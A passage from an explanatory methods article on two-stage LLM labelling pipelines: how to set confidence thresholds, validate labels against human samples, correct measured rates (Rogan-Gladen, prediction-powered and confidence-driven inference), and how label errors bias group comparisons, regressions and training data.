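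Jev's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. When its confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was wrong on 7.9% of these misleading pairs, compared with 3.0% of pairs whose answers had the same style. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the pipeline would have scored 89.1% on the misleading pairs, one percentage point below GPT-6. To match GPT-6, the pipeline would have had to send it 76% of them. A yes/no labeller doesn't compare two answers, but a message that is full of medical terms and doesn't ask for advice might cause a similar error.

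Jev is no longer the only option for the first stage. Li and colleagues found six open models of the same kind with about the same accuracy, though they didn't test them in a pipeline. A researcher could run these models on private texts without sending the texts to a company.

### The yes/no results

The main yes/no test was whether a passage of evidence supported an answer to a question. Half of the 3,000 answers were correct, and the other half contained false or invented information (hallucinations). In the table, "yes" means "hallucinated".

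| | Jev | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Sensitivity | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| Specificity | 94.4% | 97.1% |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have sent 17% of the answers to GPT-6 and given an accuracy of 88.2%, at a fifth of GPT-6's cost. A threshold of 0.99 would have sent 31% and matched GPT-6's 88.4%, at about a third of the cost. The researchers took these results from the same answers they used to compare thresholds, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse. Of Jev's 381 apparent errors, 171 had a confidence of at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would not have sent them to GPT-6.

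Two other yes/no tests had worse results. In the first, Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 checked 400 summaries for hallucinations against the original documents. Each agreed with the labels 69% to 70% of the time.

The second used 200 general chatbot answers, with no evidence supplied and no web search. People had marked half of the answers as containing hallucinations. The three models agreed with those labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence was no help in finding its errors. Li and colleagues didn't run GPT-6 on these answers. It might have done better, but a first model this confident when wrong would send few of its errors for review.

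### Why the second judge helped more than in other studies

Rao and Callison-Burch found that pipelines starting with Jev barely beat the best single judge. Their results differ from those of Li and colleagues partly because Li and colleagues mainly asked whether a pipeline could match an expensive judge for less money, which is easier than beating it.

The studies also agree that GPT-6 repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. Jev gave 2,332 items a confidence of 1, and Jev and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of them. About 50 of Jev's verdicts on these items disagreed with the supplied labels, though some of those labels were probably wrong.

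GPT-6 was much more useful where Jev was unsure. It was right on 63 of the 96 items that Jev got wrong with confidence below 0.6. On JudgeBench as a whole, it corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. The strength of the model alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-6 is stronger than the cheap second judges that Rao and Callison-Burch mainly used, but their more expensive judges also repeated about 95% of Jev's confident errors on graded criteria.

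The type of question probably matters more. A strong model can work out the answers to JudgeBench questions, but more reasoning can't reveal how strictly a particular group of raters marks essays. Across the benchmarks, GPT-6 beat Jev by 28 points on logic puzzles, 14 on maths and 13 on code. The two were within about two points of each other on questions that could be settled from the text alone, such as whether evidence supported an answer.

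Accuracy also depended on the difficulty of the items. Jev and GPT-6 were both more than 99% accurate on the 3,286 items that 13 other language models all got right, but both scored 9.6% on the 311 items that at least ten of the 13 got wrong. GPT-6's advantage over Jev came almost entirely from the items in between.

Many yes/no questions about texts require more reading than reasoning. For example, a message's wording usually makes clear whether it asks for medical advice, so a stronger second judge may add only a little accuracy. The pipeline would then mainly save money compared with running the stronger judge on every message. Ibrahim and Zaki's social-science results fit this pattern, since putting Jev in front of Gemini cut the cost but barely changed accuracy.

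### When the reference label is wrong

Some of the apparent errors in the yes/no test were mistakes in the reference labels. Li and colleagues took 240 of the 3,000 answers, and a team member examined each one on which either judge contradicted the reference label, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 answers, and on 24 of those the evidence didn't support the label. In 23 cases, an answer was labelled hallucinated even though the evidence supported it.

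Correcting the labels raised Jev's measured accuracy on the 240 answers from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead of Jev.

Both judges contradicted the human label on 15 JudgeBench pairs. The human check supported the judges on one of these and the label on four, and was inconclusive on ten. These results don't show that two models are usually right when they both contradict a human label.

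The corrected accuracy figures are also probably too high. Both judges agreed with the reference label on 204 of the 240 answers, and the team checked only six of those. If a reference label was wrong and both judges agreed with it, the team would almost certainly have missed the error. Rechecking only disagreements therefore tends to overstate a pipeline's accuracy. If 3% of the unchecked labels were wrong, GPT-6's true accuracy would be about 96%, not 98.3%.

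Even a small error rate in the human labels can distort the results when true yes items are rare. Suppose the merged labels in the invented example are correct for 832 of the 1,000 true yes messages and wrong for 322 of the other 9,000. If the person checking them mislabels 2% of messages at random, 180 true no messages get a reference label of yes. Nearly all of these have a correct merged label of no, which is counted as a miss. Measured accuracy falls only from 95.1% to 93.3%, but measured sensitivity falls from 83% to 71%.

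### How often people agree with one another

A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. The two people in the invented example agree with each other on 96.1% of messages, but a perfect labeller would agree with each of them on 98%. A model that matches the human agreement rate, as the Walmart pipeline did (its raters agreed with one another 89% of the time), may therefore still have room to improve.

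*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots reply when a user challenges an answer. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 32,340 replies, and one expert labelled 320 of them by hand. A second expert labelled 100 of the 320 without seeing the other labels. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Question | Model and first expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
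| Did the reply explicitly apologise? (yes/no) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Was the original claim maintained, softened, dropped or replaced? | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| All four questions with several categories | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Agreement was nearly perfect on the yes/no question, which is about something a reader can point to in the text. Having only two possible answers doesn't guarantee such high agreement. When the researchers merged the four outcomes for the claim into two, roughly "kept" and "dropped", kappa rose only to 0.67 for both comparisons.

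The model can also differ from people in ways that similar kappas don't show. On the four-way question about the claim, the model seemed to agree with the first expert about as well as the second expert did. But the two experts gave the same label to 69 of their 100 shared replies, and the model matched them on only 31 of those 69. With two categories, it matched the experts' shared label 85% of the time, so the disagreement was mainly about how much a claim had to change before it counted as softened. Researchers should therefore also check how often the model matches the labels that people agree on.

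### People who see the model's answer first

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, people saw the models' answers before settling disputed yes/no labels for whether a summary contained hallucinations. When the two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the final label matched the models' answer in 15 of 21 cases in one dataset and 55 of 63 in the other.

The direction of the disagreement made a large difference. When both models labelled a summary as containing a hallucination and quoted the words at fault, the final decision matched their label in 43 of 44 cases. When both labelled a summary as free of hallucinations, it matched in 27 of 40. A quotation may help a reader spot a real error, or it may just be persuasive. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group that worked without the models' answers. The blind check by Li and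 colleagues also favoured the models on most faulty-looking labels, which suggests that persuasion doesn't fully explain the result.

The effect Langner and colleagues found is small, but an effect of that size can matter when the merged labels are only 1.6 points more accurate than the first model's. Blind labelling is therefore worth the extra time for the sample used to measure the pipeline's accuracy.

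### A validation sample

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label 16,524 texts from nine language models as hateful, not hateful or a refusal to answer. To check these labels, they labelled 100 random texts from each model by hand. Every model had written the same number of texts, so the 900 hand-labelled texts represent the whole collection without weighting.

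GPT-5-mini separated hateful texts from the rest with a sensitivity of 91.9% and a precision of 78.5%. About 234 of the 900 texts were hateful, which gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 88% to 95%. Agreement varied widely by source. The labels disagreed with people's on 36% of the texts from OPT, an older model, and on none of those from GPT-5-nano.

A two-stage pipeline similarly divides items into those that keep the first model's label and those sent to a second judge, so a researcher should sample each group at random once the prompts and threshold are final. The people labelling the sample should see the two groups mixed together, without the models' labels, the confidence scores or any sign of which items went to the second judge.

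In the invented example, the researcher samples 800 of the 8,000 kept messages and 250 of the 2,000 sent ones. Each kept message in the sample therefore represents ten messages, and each sent message represents eight. The counts below are what the researcher would expect on average if the human labels were right.

| Human label | Finished label | Kept sample | Sent sample | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
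| Yes | Yes | 48 | 44 | 832 |
| Yes | No | 12 | 6 | 168 |
| No | Yes | 13 | 24 | 322 |
| No | No | 727 | 176 | 8,678 |

sensitivity = 832 / (832 + 168) = 83.2%

specificity = 8,678 / (8,678 + 322) = 96.4%

The bootstrap is a simple way to get intervals. A program draws 800 messages from the kept sample and 250 from the sent sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates sensitivity and specificity. It does this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each. Here the intervals would be roughly 76% to 90% for sensitivity and 95.4% to 97.5% for specificity.

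The interval for sensitivity is wide because the sample contains only 110 true yes messages. Halving its width would take about four times as many hand labels. Most of the uncertainty comes from the kept messages, so extra labels are most useful there, especially among "no" labels just above the threshold. The researcher can treat these "no" labels as a third group with its own weight. If a group's sample contains no errors, the bootstrap wrongly gives an error rate of zero with no uncertainty, the same flaw as in the lower-bound rule. That group needs an exact binomial bound instead.

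A second person should label a random part of the sample blind, to measure how often people agree. That person should also recheck the 55 messages on which the human and finished labels differ, mixed with a random selection of those on which they match. Rechecking only the differences would find the human mistakes that count against the pipeline but miss those that count in its favour. If the pipeline has stored its first labels, the 250 messages sent for review can also be used to estimate the repair and damage rates without further labelling.

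## How remaining label errors distort results

After the second judge's review, 490 of the 10,000 labels in the invented example are still wrong, with 323 false "yes" labels and 167 false "no" labels. (The validation sample gave 322 and 168 because of rounding.) The harm these errors do depends on how the researcher uses the labels.

### A reported rate

The simplest use of the labels is to report how many messages ask for medical advice. In the finished labels, 1,156 messages are marked yes, 833 correctly and 323 incorrectly. The measured rate is therefore 11.56%, while the true rate is 10%. Before the review, the measured rate was 12.5%.

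The rate is off by only 156 messages because missed messages and false "yes" labels partly cancel, so a rate can be close to correct even when many labels are wrong. Of the 167 missed messages, 120 were kept without review. Even with a perfect second judge, those 120 misses would remain, along with 130 false "yes" labels. The measured rate would then be 10.1%, which is almost exactly right, although 12% of the people who asked for advice would be missing.

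The measured rate depends on the true rate and the two error rates:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The finished labels have a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 96.4%, so the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 18% and too low when it is above that. A true rate of 50% would be measured as 43%, and a true rate of 1% as 4.4%. If the true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the measured rate would rise only from 4.4% to 5.2%, so a researcher following a rare topic over time could miss most of a large change.

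### Correcting the rate

Solving that equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the finished labels, this is (0.1156 + 0.9641 − 1) / (0.8330 + 0.9641 − 1), or 0.0797 / 0.7971, which is 10%.

The researcher has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, however, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, it rests on

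variance = [M + (1 − true rate)² × S₀ + true rate² × S₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here M, S₀ and S₁ are the variances of the measured rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. M shrinks as the model labels more texts, but only more hand labels can shrink the other two.

Correcting the rate with the 1,050 hand labels in the validation sample gives a 95% interval of about 8.5% to 11.5%. A researcher who assumed the finished labels were correct and treated the messages as a sample from a larger stream would report an interval of 10.9% to 12.2%, which is less than half as wide and doesn't contain the true rate.

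Specificity adds more uncertainty to the estimated rate than sensitivity does, even though the sample measures specificity far more precisely. Nine in ten messages are true no, so a small error in the specificity estimate affects many messages. When the true rate is low, a researcher who wants a more precise estimate of it should not spend the whole budget on finding true yes messages.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

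Sometimes the model's labels aren't worth using. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than a rate based on the same number of hand labels alone. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, this holds only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both figures are 85%, the corrected rate is never more precise. With the invented labels, it is more precise even at a true rate of 10%, because their specificity is high. But the weighted hand labels alone would give an interval of about 8.2% to 11.8%, only slightly wider than the corrected one.

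### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates. It measures how far the model's labels are from the human ones in the sample, on average, and subtracts that from the measured rate:

estimate = measured rate − average of (model label − human label)

With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the assigned label minus the correct label is 1 for a false "yes", −1 for a missed "yes", and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, these differences average 1.56 percentage points, and subtracting that from the measured 11.56% gives an estimate of 10%. The interval is about 8.7% to 11.3%, slightly narrower than the one from the correction formula.

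Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this advantage is general. In large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. A tuned version, which gives less weight to the model's labels when they are poor, is even more precise. For yes/no labels in large samples, no method can be more precise than the tuned version without extra information or assumptions.

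The differences are largest when the judge is weak, because the correction formula then divides by a number close to zero. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbots people would prefer, for three pairs of chatbots. The judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing. Human votes were available for a tenth of the comparisons. The table gives the average widths of the 90% intervals.

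| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 76 to 96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Tuned version | 27 to 30 |

Treating the judges' verdicts as correct was worse than any of these. For three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the interval never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits. The tuned version wasn't impressive either. Each split had only 41 to 49 human votes, and the standard formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide from those votes alone, so judges this poor seem to have added nothing.

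The correction formula is better when the hand labels come from an older collection, which is common. Suppose the true rate rises to 20% the next month, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The measured rate is then 19.5%. The correction formula adjusts this to 20%, but subtracting last month's 1.56 points gives 18%. Lee and colleagues show that most other corrections fail in the same way when the true rate changes.

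Sensitivity and specificity may change, though. If the new messages are about an illness that the first model often misreads, sensitivity will fall and both methods will give the wrong answer. For a fixed collection, drawing a random sample from it and using prediction-powered inference is safer.

### Differences between groups

If a pipeline has the same error rates in two groups, its errors make the difference between them look smaller:

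measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With the finished labels, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose half of the invented messages came from phones and half from computers, and 10% of each group ask for medical advice. The computer messages are longer and mention more illnesses in passing, so they get more false "yes" labels.

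| | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True yes | 500 | 500 |
| True yes found | 400 | 433 |
| False yes labels | 90 | 233 |
| Measured rate | 9.8% | 13.3% |
| Corrected with the overall error rates | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The labels show a gap of 3.5 points between the two groups, with a p-value below one in a million on an ordinary significance test. Adding more messages would only make this false result look more certain. Correcting both groups with the overall error rates widens the gap to 4.4 points, because that correction magnifies every difference, real or not.

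Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found the same problem in real data. They compared automatic labels with expert ones on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Each label records whether a sentence appeals to one of 19 values, such as security or achievement. The experts found appeals to novelty and excitement in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, a gap of 4.8 points. With labels from the main classifier, whose threshold was tuned for F1, the gap was 8.5 points. With labels from Gemma-2-9B, a small and now old language model, these appeals were more common in news than in manifestos.

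Correcting counts with shared error rates inflated differences by up to 3.9 times. Using expert-labelled documents from each group worked much better. In comparisons between nine source languages, this method detected 86% of the differences that were significant in the expert labels, while simple counts detected 49%. About 20 labelled documents per group were enough to improve on simple counts for the clearest differences. The classifiers in this study were weak, so a good two-stage pipeline should distort results less. Some differences in the expert labels may also be artefacts, because a different team annotated each language. Experts marked a value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the English ones.

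A researcher who plans to compare groups should therefore hand-label a separate sample from each group, which is expensive. If the hypothetical researcher split the 1,050 hand labels between phones and computers, the corrected gap would be uncertain by about three points either way.

### Regressions and wrong conclusions

A regression that predicts a yes/no label from group membership also compares two groups, so it has the same problems. The label can also be a predictor. Suppose that 40% of people who ask for medical advice return to the chatbot the next day, compared with 20% of everyone else. Only 72% of the finished "yes" labels are right, and about 2% of the "no" labels should be "yes". If the errors are otherwise unrelated to returning, the measured return rates will be 34.4% and 20.4%, a difference of 14 points instead of 20. With the first model's labels alone, the difference would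 be 12.3 points, so the second judge recovers less than a quarter of the difference lost to the first model's errors.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such distortions change a study's conclusion. They use "hacking" to mean wrong conclusions caused by a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended them. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and converted questions with several answers into yes/no questions. Then they had 18 models produce 13 million labels.

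The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each regression once with human labels and once with model labels, then compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance level.

| Model | Reported a difference that human labels did not show | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
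|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

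Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. On one task, some model and prompt combinations with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk. Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable, partly by definition, because a tiny change in the labels can move a p-value from just under 5% to just over it. In about 60% of the wrong conclusions, the estimates from human and model labels differed by more than chance would explain. In the rest, the two estimates were close enough that it may be too strong to call the conclusions wrong.

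All 18 models are now old, and each labelled texts once, without a second judge. Newer models would probably do better, but the same mechanism applies to them.

The study also tested how easily a dishonest researcher could get a chosen result. By picking among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. A two-stage pipeline adds more choices, including the threshold, the second judge and its prompt.

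The usual safeguard is to register these choices before seeing any results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers also commit to using a model that doesn't exist yet. In its preregistered test, six of the seven configurations that had produced a wrong result with one model did not do so with the first eligible model released afterwards. Seven configurations is a small sample, but the method is easy to adopt.

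### What human labels achieved

Baumann and colleagues also tried 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. To choose which texts people would label, they sampled at random, took the texts with the lowest model confidence, or used a small model that predicted the first model's errors. They then used the human labels alone, replaced the model's labels with them, or used them in a statistical correction.

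Replacing the model's labels with human ones did little to lower the rate of false differences, which stayed between 30% and 38%. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model labels, the rate was about 10%. Statistical correction could bring the rate down to the intended 5%, but it also missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than uncorrected labels did. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model.

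This result probably overstates how well human labels perform. The datasets had at most about 10,000 texts, and the reference was the conclusion from human labels on the whole dataset, so a sample of 1,000 could make up anywhere from 10% to 70% of the labels behind that reference. A sample of 1,000 from a million texts would not have this advantage.

Choosing low-confidence texts for people to label, instead of random ones, made hardly any difference. However, the researchers had first removed every text on which human annotators disagreed, and those are often the texts on which a model has good reason to be unsure. The result may therefore be weaker evidence against two-stage labelling than it seems. How people's labels enter the calculation also matters more than which texts they read.

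### Using confidence without adding bias

Confidence-driven inference, from Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, uses low confidence to decide where people label more often. Every text has some chance of going to a person, and the researcher records that chance. For a rate, the estimate is the average over all texts of

λ × model label + (human label − λ × model label) × (1 / sampling probability, if a person labelled the text; otherwise 0)

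The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust the model. If λ is 1, the formula starts from the model's label and adds a correction for each text that a person has labelled. A text with a one-in-twelve chance of selection counts twelve times when a person labels it, because it also stands for eleven similar texts that nobody checked. On average over all the samples that could have been drawn, these weights make the corrections add up to the right total, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model's labels or confidence scores are, though bad confidence scores make it less precise.

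The best probability of sampling a message for people to label is roughly proportional to the square root of the chance that its current label is wrong. In the invented example, 12% of the messages sent to the second judge still have a wrong label afterwards, compared with 3.1% of the kept ones. The square roots of these rates differ by a factor of about two, so if people can label 1,000 messages, each sent message should have a one-in-six chance of selection and each kept message a one-in-twelve chance.

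People would then find about 43 false "yes" labels and 18 missed ones. The same 1,000 human labels lead to very different rates, depending on how the researcher uses them:

| Use of the 1,000 human labels | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.56% |
| Replace the finished labels on those messages | 11.3% |
| Weight the corrections by sampling probability | 10.0% |

Replacing labels repairs only the errors that people happened to see. Weighting uses those errors to estimate all the others.

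If people review only the items below a confidence threshold, the items above it have no chance of being sampled, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. A pipeline that already sends doubtful items to people can fix this by also sending them a random sample of the confident ones.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities, such as the share of left-leaning news articles and the effect of hedging words on how polite a request sounds. They aimed for intervals that contain the full-data result 90% of the time. With 500 human labels, their intervals contained it in 91% to 97% of trials, while intervals based only on GPT-4o's labels contained it in 0% to 90%, depending on the quantity.

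The 0% was for headlines about global warming. GPT-4o's labels suggested that words like "expert" and "proven" were more common in headlines that took global warming seriously, while human labels showed the opposite. Yet GPT-4o agreed with people more in this setting than in any of the others, with a kappa of 0.57.

The method was as precise as using 30% to 319% more human labels with no model. Results for a simpler method, which sampled at random and gave the model's labels full weight, ranged from a 17% loss to a 61% gain. Part of the first method's advantage may come from tuning λ, which the simpler method didn't do, rather than from the confidence scores. In the invented example with 1,000 hand labels, sampling doubtful messages twice as often improves precision only as much as adding about 110 more labels. This fits Baumann and colleagues' finding that the choice of texts made little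 difference.

### Keeping probabilities

A Boolean label also discards information. The first model's "false" for text 4117, with a confidence of 0.62, amounts to a 38% probability of "true", but in the finished table it looks the same as any other "false". *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares regressions that use the full probabilities with the same regressions using only the most likely category. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave a probability for every possible category of each text, in three collections covering opinion in news, hate speech and protests.

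Without human labels, probabilities gave better results than plain categories in only five of nine combinations of model and collection. With a simple prediction-powered correction, they were better in all nine and reduced the error in the regression results by 3% to 21%. With a more elaborate correction that learned from the human labels, they reduced the error by 0.6% to 4%, partly because that correction already made better use of the plain categories.

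On hate speech, the simple correction gave larger errors for two of the three models than the same human labels did alone, even with probabilities. The elaborate correction with probabilities did better than human labels alone in all nine cases.

The questions had more than two categories, so the gains may differ for yes/no labels, but the method works for them unchanged. Storing the probability takes no extra effort, and a two-stage pipeline should keep one from each model. Averaging uncorrected probabilities is riskier, because Yeste and Rosso found that even calibrated averages made differences between groups look too small.

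### Discarding doubtful items

Some researchers drop doubtful items instead, as Carvalho Neto did when building LegalBench-BR. In the invented example, dropping the 2,000 low-confidence messages would raise accuracy from 95.1% to 96.9% but make the reported rate of yes messages less accurate. About 400 of the 1,000 true yes messages would be dropped, so the reported rate would be 7.6%, close to the true rate among the remaining messages (7.5%) but well below the true rate in the full set (10%).

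None of the corrections above can repair this if the hand labels come only from the messages that are left. They would accurately recover the 7.5%, which is the share among the remaining messages rather than all messages. Discarding messages can also create an apparent difference between groups. If the model is unsure about more of the messages from phones, and the discarded ones are often requests for advice, phones will seem to have fewer requests than they do.

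### Training sets

When labels serve as training data, the effect of an error depends on whether it follows a pattern. Suppose that the 490 errors were spread at random among messages of each true label. A new model trained on the finished labels would then learn

probability of a "yes" label = 0.036 + 0.797 × probability of a true yes

A cutoff of 0.5 on the left corresponds to about 0.58 on the right, so the new model would predict yes slightly too rarely. With enough training examples, it could still be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

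Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If the pipeline always mislabels questions about taking medicine with food as not asking for advice, the new model will learn the same mistake, and more training examples will reinforce it. Confident errors shared by both judges are likely to follow a pattern. On the empathy task in Ibrahim and Zaki's study, a small model trained on human labels did far better than any of the language models. Had it been trained on a language model's labels, it would probably have learned that model's interpretation of "empathy" instead.

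Testing the new model on more labels from the same pipeline would hide the problem. A model that copied every one of the pipeline's mistakes would score 100%, while one that labelled every message correctly would score 95.1%. The test set therefore needs human labels, even if the training set has none.

A trained model also needs a threshold, and a good F1 score doesn't guarantee accurate counts. Yeste and Rosso's classifier, trained on expert labels, found 39% too few mentions of values with the default threshold of 0.5 and 28% too many with thresholds tuned for F1. When the thresholds were set so that the classifier labelled each value as often as the experts did, its total was within 1% of theirs, and its F1 score was the same as with the tuned thresholds. Setting a new model's thresholds to match the finished labels would reproduce those labels' measured rate of 11.56%, so the researcher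 should match the corrected rate instead.

Dropping doubtful items lowers the share of wrong training labels from 4.9% to 3.1%, but it removes 40% of the true yes examples, including most of those near the boundary that the new model has to learn. Training on probabilities could be a compromise because it keeps those examples without presenting them as certain. Wang and Li point to earlier work that trained models on the spread of human annotators' votes, though their experiments tested only regressions. Comparing dropping items with training on probabilities for a particular question requires two training runs and one human-labelled test set.
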